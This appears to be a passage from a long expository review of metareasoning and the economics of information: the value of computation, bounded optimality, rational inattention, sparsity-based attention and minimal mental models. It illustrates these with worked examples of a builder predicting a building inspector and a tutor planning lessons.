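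Which computation is best depends on what else the agent could do. In another of their examples, one option is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and another is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with equal probabilities. The agent can find out the exact value of either, but doing so reduces its payoff by 0.2. If it has no other good option, it should investigate the first. It would otherwise choose the second, which is worth 1 on average, but would switch if the first turned out to be worth 1.5. Investigating only the second wouldn't change its choice, since even 0.25 is better than the first option's average of 0. But if the agent also has a safe option worth 1, it should start with the second, which might turn out to be worth 0.75 more than the safe option, while the first could be worth at most 0.5 more. So an agent can't rank facts about a person by how much they are worth knowing until it knows its own alternatives.

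### Where the myopic rule fails

Suppose the builder must first learn the inspector's abbreviations, which costs 0.2 and yields a prediction that is right 53 percent of the time. The totals in the table stay the same but now include this 0.2. A model with this accuracy never changes the builder's choice, so the step alone has a value of −0.2. A builder who follows the myopic rule therefore skips the step and chooses the standard plan, losing the net gain of 12.8 from going on to 0.8 in order to avoid a cost of 0.2. If the builder had already known the abbreviations, the same rule would have led to 0.8.

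Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the myopic rule recommends a computation, the best policy also performs some computation, so the rule can stop too early but never too late. Its recommendation to stop is correct if it would also recommend stopping in every state that further computation could lead to. The builder's case doesn't meet this condition because the rule would recommend continuing once the abbreviations were resolved.

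Callaway and colleagues explain that the myopic rule is best when each computation improves the decision less than the one before. They illustrate the opposite case with an official who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Failing to evacuate a city that is then hit would be terrible, so one reassuring simulation may not be enough to call off an evacuation. The myopic rule would then give the first simulation no value, even though two or more simulations together could change the decision.

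Learning about people may also often bring little benefit at first. A few facts about a stranger's values may not change what an agent does, although knowing more would. An agent that decided separately whether each fact was worth learning would then learn less about people than its own goals justify.

How much the single-step assumption matters varies by task. Russell and Wefald showed in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* that it is "untenable in general," but their Othello program, which relied on it, still beat alpha-beta search soundly. Callaway and colleagues found larger losses in a simple task where a program predicted which of two outcomes would occur, gaining 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. It could first gather up to 29 pieces of evidence, with a penalty for each. In the cases where the best policy used more than one piece, a rule that the program learned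 from experience did 20.3 percent better on average than the myopic, single-step rule. The learned rule was never more than 5.19 percent worse than the best policy.

The learned rule combines two easily computed estimates of a computation's benefit. The myopic value is an underestimate because it ignores everything that might follow the computation, while the value of perfect information is an overestimate because it assumes the agent will learn everything. The true benefit lies between them, and the program learned how much weight to give each. When each computation carried a large penalty, the best policy rarely went beyond one step, and the program put almost all the weight on the myopic value.

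Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, illustrate a similar range with two rooms, one containing two boxes of money and the other five. A visitor may enter one room and take one box. The rooms are equally good if the boxes stay closed until the visitor chooses, but the room with five is better if the visitor can look inside all its boxes after entering. An agent that ignores its own future thinking would value the rooms equally. Sezener and Dayan instead assume that the agent will settle all its remaining questions later. This overstates how much the agent will find out, but it gives value to options that leave more to find out.

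### The regress

Deciding whether to think also takes thinking. The builder spent time computing the net gains above, and working out first whether that arithmetic was worth doing would have taken time too. The same question applies to that earlier decision, so if every decision about thinking needed one before it, the builder would never open a folder.

Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, prove that choosing computations isn't always quick. In one of their examples, a newspaper company has fleets of delivery trucks in three cities and can save money by spending computing time on better routes. Even though the company knows exactly how much each hour of computing would save for each fleet, dividing the hours among the fleets is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Five hours of computing save at most 2.5, while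 six hours save 4 if the company spends them all on the third fleet, so one extra hour changes the whole plan.

Choosing which options to investigate is NP-hard, even if each investigation takes a single step and can have only two results. For example, a robot may dig for gold, silver or copper at three different sites and has time for two tests. It should test for silver first. If it finds some, it should then test for gold, the only metal worth more. If it doesn't, it should test for copper. In general, the number of such conditional plans is enormous.

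Their strongest result is that finding out what situation an agent is in, using a limited number of questions, is PSPACE-hard. That makes it at least as hard as any problem a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Of the cases they consider, this is the most like working out what someone wants. Suppose a robot at the edge of a gap needs to know whether it is facing a staircase, a hole or a canyon. If it has time for one question, it should ask whether it is indoors, but if it has time for two, it should first drop something into the gap and listen. The best first question can therefore depend on how many more will follow, which the myopic rule ignores.

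These results describe the worst cases, and Conitzer and Sandholm say they don't intend them as an argument against metareasoning. If returns diminish from the start, for example, the newspaper's problem becomes easy. But the results do show that an agent can't always find the best amount of thinking with negligible computation.

### Ways to stop the regress

One answer is to keep the highest level of thinking brief and leave it out of the optimization. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, divide an agent's total time into time for solving the problem, time for planning how to solve it, and a small constant amount for deciding how to divide the rest. They account for that constant but don't ask whether the time is worth spending.

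In their simplest model there is no planning. After *t* seconds of work, an answer has a value of 1 − e^(−kt), where *k* measures how quickly the work pays off. The value rises fast at first, then ever more slowly toward 1. If each second of delay costs *c*, the agent should stop when another second would add exactly as much as it costs, which happens at

t = −ln(c/k) / k.

With *k* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.04, the agent should work for 9.16 seconds and can expect a net value of 0.23. If the penalty for delay doubles to *c* = 0.08, it should stop after 2.23 seconds and can expect only 0.02. When *c* is 0.1 or more, it shouldn't start. Horvitz and Breese assume that applying the formula takes a hundredth of a second, so it matters little whether that step was itself worthwhile.

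Planning complicates the model because it can speed up the work, so it may deserve a large share of the agent's time. If the speed of the work is proportional to the time spent planning, for example, the agent should spend half its time planning. All this requires the agent to know how its results improve with more thinking. It might know this for a type of calculation it has performed thousands of times, but it is less likely to know it when trying to understand a stranger.

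Experience can supply some of that knowledge. Callaway and colleagues suggest that people avoid the regress by learning which thoughts tend to be useful. When Garry Kasparov played the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, the computer examined 200 million positions a second and Kasparov about three, yet Kasparov lost by only 3.5 to 2.5. Someone who has learned which options to consider doesn't have to calculate the value of considering them. The learning takes computation too, but the agent can spread it over many decisions. Researchers have begun to train language models to ration their thinking in a similar way.

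The economist Barton Lipman asked instead whether the regress makes theories of limited rationality inconsistent. Economists often assume that people with limited abilities choose the best decision procedure available to them. But choosing that procedure may be harder than the original decision, and adding a procedure for choosing procedures only moves the difficulty up a level. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991), Lipman follows the regress past every finite level to reach a model of how the agent sees all its options, including every way of improving how it sees them. Because the agent has nothing outside the model to consult, it must choose the option it perceives as best. Lipman concludes that assuming this kind of optimal choice is consistent with limited rationality.

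This removes the contradiction but doesn't help the builder much. An agent can choose the option that seems best to it and still choose badly. If it underrates the files, it will leave them in the cabinet.

### Whether calculating is ever rational

Schwarz, in *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, gives a related argument without a regress. Decision theory requires an agent to choose the option with the highest expected utility, not to calculate which option that is. Suppose the builder can choose the bold plan, choose the standard plan, or calculate their expected utilities and then choose. Calculating leads to one of the two plans, which the builder could have chosen directly, so its expected utility is between 40 and 45, minus the utility lost by calculating. That is less than 45, so the builder should choose the standard plan without calculating. The same reasoning applies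 to any decision, so it seems that an agent should never calculate.

The argument assumes that the result of the calculation doesn't depend on the state of the world. Schwarz defends this assumption by arguing that the result depends only on the agent's own probabilities and utilities. One of the two replies Schwarz discusses is that calculating competes with other ways of deciding, such as trusting one's instincts, and not with the plans themselves. This would make calculating rational in some cases, but the agent must then choose a way of deciding, which threatens to restart the regress. Schwarz adds that a traveler at a fork in the road does seem able to go left, go right, or sit down and calculate.

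Schwarz's other answer goes back to logical omniscience. An agent that obeys the laws of probability and knows its own probabilities and utilities already knows the result of the calculation, so it shouldn't spend resources on it. An agent that doesn't know the result must either be unsure of its own probabilities and utilities or break the laws of probability. Schwarz argues that if it breaks those laws, it is no longer clear that it should maximize expected utility. Decision theory would first need a good model of such agents.

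The assumption of independence fails for the builder's files. The conclusion of a fuller analysis is connected with what the inspector will do, because the past rulings reflect the inspector's habits. This is why the analysis can be worth 18.8 even though the builder could choose either plan without it. Russell and Wefald's formula relies on treating the unknown result of a computation like an unknown fact about the world. Schwarz is right that standard decision theory doesn't justify this, since the theory assumes logical omniscience. Programs that use the formula play better Othello, which is evidence that it is useful but doesn't supply the missing theoretical justification.

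### Evaluating whole programs

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Devika Subramanian avoided the regress by evaluating the program that an agent runs instead of its separate actions or computations. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better, on average, in the environments where the agent has to act. By this standard, an agent isn't irrational for failing to do something that would require a faster machine.

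Schut and Wooldridge contrast bounded optimality with two other standards. An agent with calculative rationality eventually finds the action that would have been best when it began to think, but that action may be useless by the time it finishes. An agent with metalevel rationality chooses its computations in the best way, but making that choice also takes time. Bounded optimality counts the time spent on every level of thinking together, so thinking about its own thinking helps a program only if it improves the program's results.

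Working out which level of accuracy is best can leave a builder worse off than following a fixed habit. Suppose the calculation reduces the builder's gain by 2. A builder who does it and then stops at 0.8 has a net gain of 10.8, while one who stops at 0.8 out of habit gains 12.8. Even a builder who always goes on to 0.9 gains 10.9, which is more than the builder who calculates. The calculation becomes worthwhile if inspectors differ so much that a fixed habit would often be far from the best level.

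Finding the best program can still be very hard. Russell and Subramanian identify a class of designs for which it can be done efficiently. They also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well as the best program for the original machine on all sufficiently hard tasks. They show that programs can meet this standard even when the deadline isn't known in advance. For example, an agent can run a calculation that takes one second, then a better one that takes two, then one that takes four, and so on. Whenever the deadline comes, the last finished calculation will have used at least about a quarter of the time so far, so a machine four times as fast would make up for the loss. Russell and Subramanian propose using such programs as parts of larger systems.

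A designer, natural selection or a training process can search for a good program before the agent ever acts. The agent's model of people might then be about as detailed as is worth the computation, even though the agent has never considered whether to refine it. But that level of detail would suit the decisions that shaped the program. If the agent later faced higher stakes, or dealt with the same people far more often, it might know too little about them.

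## Economic models of how much to learn

Economists and computer scientists have worked out how the amount an agent should know depends on the resources needed to acquire the knowledge and on how the agent will use it. Their models differ mainly in what the agent spends those resources on.

### When a little knowledge is worth nothing

In *A Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (1984), Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that, under conditions that look mild, the first small amount of information is worth nothing, whereas the first unit of most goods is worth the most. Unless the information is useless altogether, its returns must then increase over some range.

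For example, the builder's model of the inspector is worth nothing until its accuracy reaches about 0.535, and each percentage point above that is worth 0.71.

The builder has only two plans, but the result also holds for agents that can adjust their choices slightly in response to a weak hint. Suppose a cook chooses how spicy to make a guest's dinner, on a scale from 0 to 1. The guest wants either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the cook's loss is the square of the difference between the spiciness chosen and the spiciness wanted. With no information, the cook chooses 0.5 and loses 0.25. A hint that is right with probability 0.5 + θ moves the best choice to 0.5 + θ or 0.5 − θ and reduces the average loss by θ². A hint that is right 51 percent of the time therefore reduces the average loss by 0.0001, while one that is right 60 percent of the time reduces it by 0.01, a hundred times as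 much.

If each percentage point of accuracy above 50 percent subtracts 0.003 from the cook's payoff, a hint that is right 75 percent of the time subtracts 0.075 and adds only 0.0625. Finding out for certain subtracts 0.15 and adds 0.25. The cook should therefore either ask nothing or find out exactly what the guest wants.

Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, explain that the theorem requires the probability of each signal in each state to change smoothly as the amount of information rises from zero. It also requires that when the agent has almost no information, its best action after any signal is close to the action it would take with none. A tiny amount of information could then help in only two ways. It could change the action slightly, but a slight change from the best action gains almost nothing. Or it could change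 how often each signal appears, but this hardly matters if the agent does nearly the same thing after every signal.

The result fails if the agent starts out undecided. If the standard plan paid 40, the builder's two plans would tie, and every percentage point of accuracy above one half would be worth 0.72 from the start. The result also fails if the evidence is rare but conclusive. Suppose that when the inspector is going to approve, the top folder has a 1 percent chance of containing a letter that says so. Opening that folder is worth 0.6 × 0.01 × 55 = 0.33, and a 2 percent chance would be worth twice as much. De Lara and Gilotte (2007), in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, found a condition on the evidence alone that makes the first information worthless to every agent, whatever its goals. If the evidence doesn't meet that condition,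 some agent would gain from it.

Chade and Schlee prove that measuring information in different units doesn't remove the problem, because the cost has to be converted to the new units too. The returns depend on how much accuracy an agent gets for its money. Several economists found steadily diminishing returns by assuming that the agent pays for independent observations. The precision of an average improves with the square root of the number of observations, so the first few add accuracy quickly. But Chade and Schlee construct a decision in which returns increase even under this assumption, and they admit that "we know precious little about how to choose functional forms" for producing information.

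Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, gets the opposite result from Radner and Stiglitz by letting the agent choose its evidence. Whitmeyer measures information by how far it moves the agent's probabilities on average, and assumes that the agent gets the most useful evidence for a given amount of information. The first small amount of information then always has some value if the decision isn't trivial. To see why, suppose the builder consults a perfect model of the inspector on one project in ten, chosen at random. This uses a tenth of the information on average and gains a tenth of the value. If the agent gets the least useful evidence instead, the first small amount of information is almost always worthless.

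The value of a little knowledge about a person therefore depends on how an agent can get it. An agent that can ask a specific question may gain from a single answer. If it must first build a general model from weak clues, it may do best with a good model or none. Chade and Schlee note that when information has increasing returns, agents don't buy small amounts of it and tend to specialize in producing it. An agent facing such returns might know a few people very well and treat everyone else alike.

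### A price on uncertainty

The economist Christopher Sims built a theory on the idea that people have access to far more information than they can take in. In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) modeled an agent that acts on information received through a channel that can carry only a limited amount at a time. Later versions often replace this limit with a penalty that grows with the amount of information the agent takes in. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, use this approach for an agent choosing one of several actions.

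The price is for removing uncertainty, which the theory measures by entropy:

entropy = −(the sum over all states of P(s) × ln P(s)).

Entropy is zero when the agent is certain and highest when all states are equally probable. The builder's entropy about the inspector is 0.67. If λ is the price of removing one unit, the agent pays

λ × (entropy before learning − average entropy after learning).

An agent that pays this cost can choose any evidence, including evidence that is reliable about some things and vague about others. Matějka and McKay justify the cost formula by imagining that the agent pays for each yes-or-no question it asks. If it asks the best questions, the average number of questions is proportional to the entropy they remove.

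They prove that the best strategy leads to a simple rule. The probability that the agent chooses action *i* is

P_i × e^(v_i/λ) / (the sum over all actions j of P_j × e^(v_j/λ)).

Here v_i is the actual value of action i, and P_i is how often the agent chooses it on average over all states. The P_i are part of the solution and reflect which actions looked good before the agent learned anything. When information is easy to get, the v_i dominate, and the agent nearly always chooses the best action. The agent mostly follows its initial beliefs when information is hard to get.

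If λ is 50, the builder chooses the bold plan 75 percent of the time when the inspector would approve it and 13 percent of the time when the inspector would refuse it. Better decisions are worth 19.9 to the builder, and attention uses up 10.1 of that. Missing an approval loses 55 and having the bold plan refused loses 95, so the builder makes the first mistake more often.

The theory also limits how finely an agent should distinguish between people. Matějka and McKay show that an agent following the best strategy never spends effort distinguishing two situations in which it would do the same thing. A builder choosing between two plans needs to sort inspectors into at most two groups, those likely to approve and those likely to refuse, however else they differ.

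*Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) applies the theory to an employer deciding whether to hire an applicant. The employer rarely rejects an excellent applicant or hires a terrible one, but makes many mistakes about borderline applicants, where mistakes matter least. The employer's prior beliefs also matter. In one example, an applicant's quality is half a unit above or below the level at which hiring is worthwhile. The employer hires without looking if the applicant's group averages about 0.4 above that level, and rejects without looking if it averages about 0.4 below, so an excellent applicant from the second group has no chance to correct the employer's first opinion.

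A new option can make it worthwhile to study someone. Matějka and McKay describe an agent that always takes a safe action and learns nothing, because it could gain little from its only alternative. They add a third action that could bring a large gain or a large loss, depending on the state. The agent now has reason to learn the state, and what it learns sometimes leads it to choose the alternative it used to ignore. Similarly, a shop might start studying its customers when it begins offering them credit, then use what it learns to decide which goods to show them.

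### Which facts about a person drop out

Someone's wants depend on a great many facts, and most models of attention are hard to solve when there are so many. Gabaix, in *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality*, proposed a simpler one. The agent starts from a default picture, in which every fact has its usual value, and chooses how much attention *m* to pay to each fact. With *m* = 0 it assumes the usual value, with *m* = 1 it uses the true value, and with *m* = 0.5 it assumes something halfway between. If the facts are uncorrelated, it chooses each *m* to minimize

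L(1 − m)²/2 + km.

The first term is the expected loss from seeing the fact imperfectly, and *k* is the price of attention. Ignoring the fact altogether loses L/2. Increasing *m* slightly reduces the loss by L(1 − m) for each unit of attention and costs *k*, so the agent stops where the two are equal:

m = max(0, 1 − k/L).

The decision-maker ignores any fact for which *L* is no greater than *k*. *L* is the product of the fact's variance, the square of how strongly the fact should affect the action, and how sharply losses grow as the action moves away from the best one.

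Suppose a tutor is planning a lesson for a new student, and the price of attention is 2. The second column of numbers below follows Gabaix's formula. The last two columns use two of Gabaix's other costs, a fixed cost of 2 for any attention at all and a cost of 2m².

| Fact about the student | L | Attention at a constant price | Attention at a fixed price | Attention at a rising price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
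| What the student already knows | 10 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.71 |
| How long the student can concentrate | 5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Whether the student prefers pictures or text | 3 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Which football team the student supports | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

With a constant price, the tutor ignores football, plans mainly around what the student knows, and adjusts slightly for the student's taste for pictures.

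A fact can drop out of the tutor's model of a student because people hardly differ on it. Nearly every student dislikes humiliation, so the tutor gains little from checking whether this one does. The tutor still takes the dislike into account, because it is part of the default picture, but can't notice the rare student who is different or see how this student departs from the average in many small ways. If a hundred unrelated facts each have an *L* of 1.5, ignoring them all loses 75, but full attention to them would cost 200.

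Ignoring several facts is worse when they are related. Suppose tired students are always short of time, and both facts call for a shorter lesson. If each has an *L* of 1.5, the tutor would ignore either one alone. But the errors from ignoring both add up, so the total loss is 3 instead of 1.5, and Gabaix's general formula gives each fact an attention of one third. An agent that judged every fact about a person separately would ignore both.

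Maćkowiak and colleagues derive a formula of the same form from the entropy cost, for an agent whose uncertainty follows a bell curve and whose losses grow with the square of its error. But the table shows that whether the agent ignores a fact entirely depends on the form of the cost. If the cost per unit of attention rises with the amount of attention, the agent attends a little to everything. Gabaix recommends a constant cost per unit because only this form lets the agent ignore some facts entirely while its behavior still changes smoothly, and says that no experiment has yet tested the exact formula. There is some evidence for partial attention. In one study Gabaix cites, shoppers responded to sales tax as if it were 35 percent of its true size.

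### Charging for the program

The models so far include a cost for getting information but none for using it. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) adds a cost for computation. The agent chooses a program, and its utility depends on both the result and the program's complexity, which could be the program's running time, memory use, size or difficulty to find. The agent may be unsure how long a program will run or whether its answer will be right. To allow for this, the model gives positive probability to mathematically impossible states, such as one in which a composite number is prime. The model therefore doesn't assume logical omniscience, which Good's proof requires.

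In one example, an agent has to guess which of two equally likely states is the true one. It can read a series of signals, each more likely to be right than wrong, and pays for every signal it reads. Eventually another signal would cost more than the agent expects to gain from it, so the agent stops reading, and its opinion depends entirely on the early signals.

Suppose an agent wants to know whether someone is trustworthy. A correct judgment is worth 1, each report about the person is right 70 percent of the time, and reading one costs 0.02. The agent does best to stop as soon as one side leads by three reports, when it is 93 percent sure. On average it reads 6.4 reports and has a net payoff of 0.80. Waiting for a lead of four would make it 97 percent sure but reduce its net payoff to 0.78.

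Halpern and colleagues use the same idea to explain how two people with access to the same evidence can reach opposite conclusions. Suppose Ana and Ben both follow the rule above. Ana starts with a good impression of the person, worth one favorable report, and Ben starts with a bad impression, worth one unfavorable report. Two favorable reports arrive, followed by four unfavorable ones. After the first two, Ana has a lead of three, decides that the person is trustworthy and stops. Ben reads all six and decides that the person is untrustworthy. If Ana had read all six too, she would have put the probability that the person is trustworthy at only 30 percent. Neither made a mistake given the reports they had read, since Ana couldn't know that the later ones would be unfavorable.

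This assumes that the person stays the same. Halpern and colleagues point out that the world changes in many important problems, and they describe simple programs with limited memory that keep responding to new signals. These programs do almost as well as possible if they have enough memory and changes are rare enough. An agent that deals with someone for years would need something similar, or it might go on trusting a friend who had become a rival.

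Computation also changes which information is valuable. In another of their examples, a number between 1 and 1,000 is locked in a safe, and learning it is worth a million dollars. The safe's combination has 40 binary digits, and someone offers to reveal the first 20. These give no information about the number inside, so in the standard calculation they are worth nothing. But they reduce the possible combinations from about a trillion to about a million. If each attempt costs a hundredth of a cent, finding the combination without the digits costs 55 million dollars on average, so it isn't worth trying. With them, the average cost is about 52 dollars, so the digits are worth nearly a million dollars.

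Facts about people can be valuable in the same way. Learning the inspector's abbreviations gives the builder almost no information about the bold plan, but it lets the builder read the files. Learning someone's native language or private jokes may reveal little about what they want, but it can make everything else they say easier to understand.

Halpern and colleagues extend the idea to the value of a conversation, in which the agent can base each question on the previous answers. An agent that gets a reward of 100 for correctly guessing a number between 1 and 100 has an expected reward of only 1 without help, but seven truthful yes-or-no answers are enough to find the number. Asking people what they want may therefore save an agent a lot of inference, if they know and are willing to say.

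### Stakes and repeated use

In all these models, an agent learns more when more depends on its decision. Under rational inattention, multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect on behavior as dividing the unit cost of information by ten. Gabaix's *L* also grows in proportion to the payoffs. If the tutor's lesson mattered only a tenth as much, the tutor would ignore every fact in the table, including what the student already knows.

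The same thing happens to the builder whose files yield four levels of accuracy. If the project is a garden shed, and every payoff is a tenth of what it was, the files still take as much work as before. No level of accuracy is now worth the work, so the builder should choose the standard plan without reading the files. But if the builder has 100 sheds to build and can use the same model for all of them, the model is worth 100 times as much and takes no more work.

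| Accuracy | Total cost | Net gain from one shed | Net gain from 100 sheds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | −0.54 | 45 |
| 0.8 | 6 | −4.12 | 182 |
| 0.9 | 15 | −12.41 | 244 |
| 0.95 | 30 | −27.06 | 264.5 |

The builder should now choose the most accurate model, which was not worth having even for the original, larger project. With one or two sheds, the builder should learn nothing. A model becomes worthwhile at three sheds, and the best accuracy is 0.8 for 4 to 12 sheds, 0.9 for 13 to 42, and 0.95 for 43 or more. So an agent that makes many small decisions about someone may need to know them better than one that makes a single large decision.

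When a task is repeated, the cost of learning is spread over every repetition, but the cost of inference recurs each time. Improving the model from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 0.355 to the value of each shed. If each prediction from the better model costs 0.4 more to run, the builder loses by using it, however many sheds there are. The cost of inference therefore limits how much detail an agent should use, even about people it deals with every day. Maćkowiak and colleagues make a similar distinction about a manager who reads hundreds of job applications. The manager needs to decide only once which parts to look at, but must still read those parts of every application.

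The sheds must also depend on the same facts. If a new inspector takes over after ten sheds, the builder can count on using knowledge specific to the old inspector only ten times. Knowledge about inspectors in general stays useful longer, which is a reason to learn what people have in common before learning how one person differs.

### Whether the costs explain anything

These models belong to an approach called resource rationality, which *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) describes as putting the cost of thinking into the agent's utility function. Critics object that a theorist who can choose the costs freely can make almost any behavior look rational. For example, if a builder stops at an accuracy of 0.6, the theorist can say that reaching 0.8 must have cost more than the 14.2 it would have added. The objection gains some force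 from Gabaix, who prefers a constant price because it makes behavior both simple and smooth.

Maćkowiak and colleagues defend entropy as a convenient benchmark for how hard it is to learn something. They say that results on the most efficient way to encode messages support it, and that many conclusions don't depend on using it. They also report evidence against it. Under an entropy measure, two equally likely possibilities are equally hard to tell apart, however similar they are, but people find it much harder to tell 49 balls from 51 than 10 from 90. Entropy may similarly underestimate how hard it is to tell a sincere compliment from a polite one.

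A cost function chosen to fit one set of decisions also makes predictions about others. Matějka and McKay derive tests that don't require knowing the agent's payoffs or beliefs. For example, if two actions each have the same consequence in one state as in another, the ratio between the probabilities of choosing them must be the same in both states, even if a third action's consequence differs. Their model also predicts that adding an exact duplicate of an option won't change how often the agent chooses the others. Experimenters can check in the laboratory whether people learn more when the stakes are higher, and it would be evidence against all the models if they didn't.

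The objection is weaker for computer programs, because engineers can measure a program's running time and memory before seeing what it decides. They still have to choose how much utility a second of computing is worth. But once they set this value for one task, they can't change it for the next just because the program learned less about its users than they expected.

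## Proofs and simulations on how detailed a model of other agents must be

Most of the economic models treat a person as one unknown fact, such as whether the inspector will approve a plan. But people also respond to what an agent does, in an enormous number of possible ways. In simulations, an agent making one narrow decision needs to distinguish only a handful of kinds of people. Proofs suggest that an agent with many different goals needs to distinguish many more.

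### A bully and 66 teachers

Pynadath and Marsella asked in *Minimal Mental Models* (2007) how many models of a teacher a school bully needs. In their simulated classroom, the bully can pick on a victim or do nothing, and an onlooker can laugh or do nothing. The teacher then has seven options: do nothing, or scold or punish the bully, the onlooker or the whole class.

The bully wants to keep his power, which he loses when the teacher punishes him. He also wants the onlooker to laugh and the victim to lose power. Bullies differ in how they weight these three aims. The teacher cares about the power of all three students, and teachers differ in how they weight the students. Each set of weights adds up to 1. Steps of 0.1 give 66 possible bullies and 66 possible teachers, while steps of 0.01 would give 5,151 of each.

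A teacher's policy specifies what she will do after each of the four combinations of the bully's and the onlooker's actions. With seven options for each combination, she has 7⁴ = 2,401 possible policies. To predict her choice, the bully works out how he and the onlooker would respond to each policy, then finds the one that suits her best.

Pynadath and Marsella gave the bully three ways to shorten his list of possible teacher models. One uses behavior equivalence, which treats two models as equivalent if they predict the same behavior. The bully works out the policy of each of the 66 candidates in turn and adds a candidate to his list only if no model already on it has the same policy. Of the 66 types of bully, 58 ended up with five models and 8 with four.

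Across all 4,356 pairings of a bully with a teacher, the teachers chose only 8 of the 2,401 policies, because most policies would be foolish. For example, no teacher would punish the bully for leaving the victim alone but not for attacking.

Another method uses utility equivalence, which holds when mistaking one model for the other does not lower the modeling agent's utility. The bully supposes that the teacher is one type but that he believes she is another. He works out what he would do if he knew her real type and what he would do under the mistake, then compares how well each would turn out against the real teacher. If the mistake would not leave him worse off, he drops the candidate model.

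In a simpler case than theirs, suppose an attack is worth 10 to the bully if the teacher ignores it, 6 if she scolds him and −5 if she punishes him, while doing nothing is worth 0. The three teachers behave differently, so behavior equivalence keeps a separate model of each. But the bully should attack whether the teacher ignores him or scolds him, so he can use one model for both. He needs a second model for the teacher who punishes, because if he mistook her for the one who ignores him, he would attack and get −5 instead of 0.

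In the full simulation, utility equivalence left 11 types of bully with two models, 8 with three and 47 with four. A bully who only wants to hurt the victim doesn't need to know whether the teacher will punish him, because he doesn't mind punishment, but he does need to know whether she will punish the onlooker, whose laughter also hurts the victim.

The last method drops a candidate if the mistake lowers the bully's expected utility by no more than a set share. The table shows how many of the 66 types kept each number of models.

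| Method | 1 model | 2 models | 3 models | 4 models | 5 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior equivalence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 58 |
| Utility equivalence | 0 | 11 | 8 | 47 | 0 |
| Tolerating a 10% loss | 7 | 45 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Tolerating a 25% loss | 16 | 44 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Tolerating a 50% loss | 29 | 35 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Tolerating a 100% loss | 52 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A bully with one model treats all teachers alike, so he doesn't need to learn anything about the one he faces. Seven types of bully can use a single model if they accept a loss of 10 percent. Another 14 types need two models even if they would accept losing everything they expected to gain, because the wrong model gives them negative utility, which is a loss of more than 100 percent.

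A short list of models saves a lot of computation, because the time the bully needs to work out his best policy grows exponentially with the number of models. He keeps a probability for each model and chooses the best policy given those probabilities. Pynadath and Marsella say that exact methods are practical with two to four models, but that 66 would require approximations.

To find the short list, however, the bully first had to work out the policy of every one of the 66 teachers and, for utility equivalence, his own best response to each. He had to examine all the differences before he knew which ones he could ignore. Pynadath and Marsella suggest comparing each candidate only with similar ones, or with a random sample, which would save some work but might leave duplicates on the list. The computation could also be worthwhile if the bully used the list often enough. But the list suits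 only one set of goals. A bully who began to care more about laughter might need a different list, and a well-behaved student would care more about the teacher's lesson plans than her punishments.

### Keeping only what planning needs

The bully makes a single choice, but an agent that plans many steps ahead needs a model of what each action leads to. It can ignore any error in the model that wouldn't affect its planning. Christopher Grimm and colleagues formalized this in 2020 as value equivalence.

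A value function assigns each state of the world a number for how good it is to be there. Given a policy and a value function, a model produces a forecast for each state:

the average, over the actions the policy might take, of [the immediate reward + the average value of the next state].

Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same forecasts for every pairing of a policy and a value function from those sets.

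Suppose a tutor's explanation can lead a student to ask a question, guess or give up. One model gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Both models put the probability of giving up at 0.3, so if every value function the tutor uses rates asking and guessing equally, the models give the same expected values and the tutor can use either.

As more policies and value functions count, fewer models remain equivalent. Grimm and colleagues proved that when all of them count, only the true model is left. With a value function that is zero everywhere, the forecast is just the reward, so an equivalent model must have every reward right. With a value function that is 1 in a single state and 0 in all others, and a policy that always takes a particular action, the forecast is the reward plus the probability that the action leads to that state. The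 model must therefore have this probability right too. The same argument applies to every action, starting state and next state, so all the model's rewards and transition probabilities must be correct. In the tutor's case, a value function that is 1 for guessing and 0 for everything else gives 0.2 under one model and 0.4 under the other.

Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, consider agents that can't learn even the simplest value-equivalent model. They imagine a world of many parts, where the agent can get a reward of at most 1 from the first part, 1/2 from the second, 1/3 from the third, and so on. A standard learning method would keep studying every part, however small its reward. Their agent concentrates on the parts that matter most. But small parts can add up. If there are 1,000 parts and each yields its maximum, the first 100 supply only 69 percent of the total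 reward.

Their agent works in rounds. It begins each round with a probability for every environment it might be in. It then finds the simplification that retains the least information while keeping the average error in its forecasts within a chosen limit. Next it draws a possible environment at random from its beliefs, simplifies it, and acts in the way that would be best if the simplified version were true. Finally, it updates its beliefs. Arumugam and Van Roy prove that the agent's expected total loss, compared with acting perfectly from the start, is at most

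√(G × K × I) + 2 × K × H × √D.

Here *K* is the number of rounds and *H* is the number of steps in each. *D* is the limit on the model's error, measured as a squared difference, and *I* is the information that a model this accurate requires. *G* measures how much the agent loses relative to what it learns. The first term is the loss while learning, and the second is the loss from using a simplified model.

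With 100 times as many rounds, the first term is 10 times as large and the second 100 times as large. An agent that will deal with the same people for longer should therefore tolerate less error in its model of them. The same bound covers an agent that can take in only a fixed amount of information, *I*, in which case *D* is the smallest error it can achieve. Arumugam and Van Roy also show that considering fewer policies and value functions never increases the information an agent needs for the same accuracy, and may reduce it.

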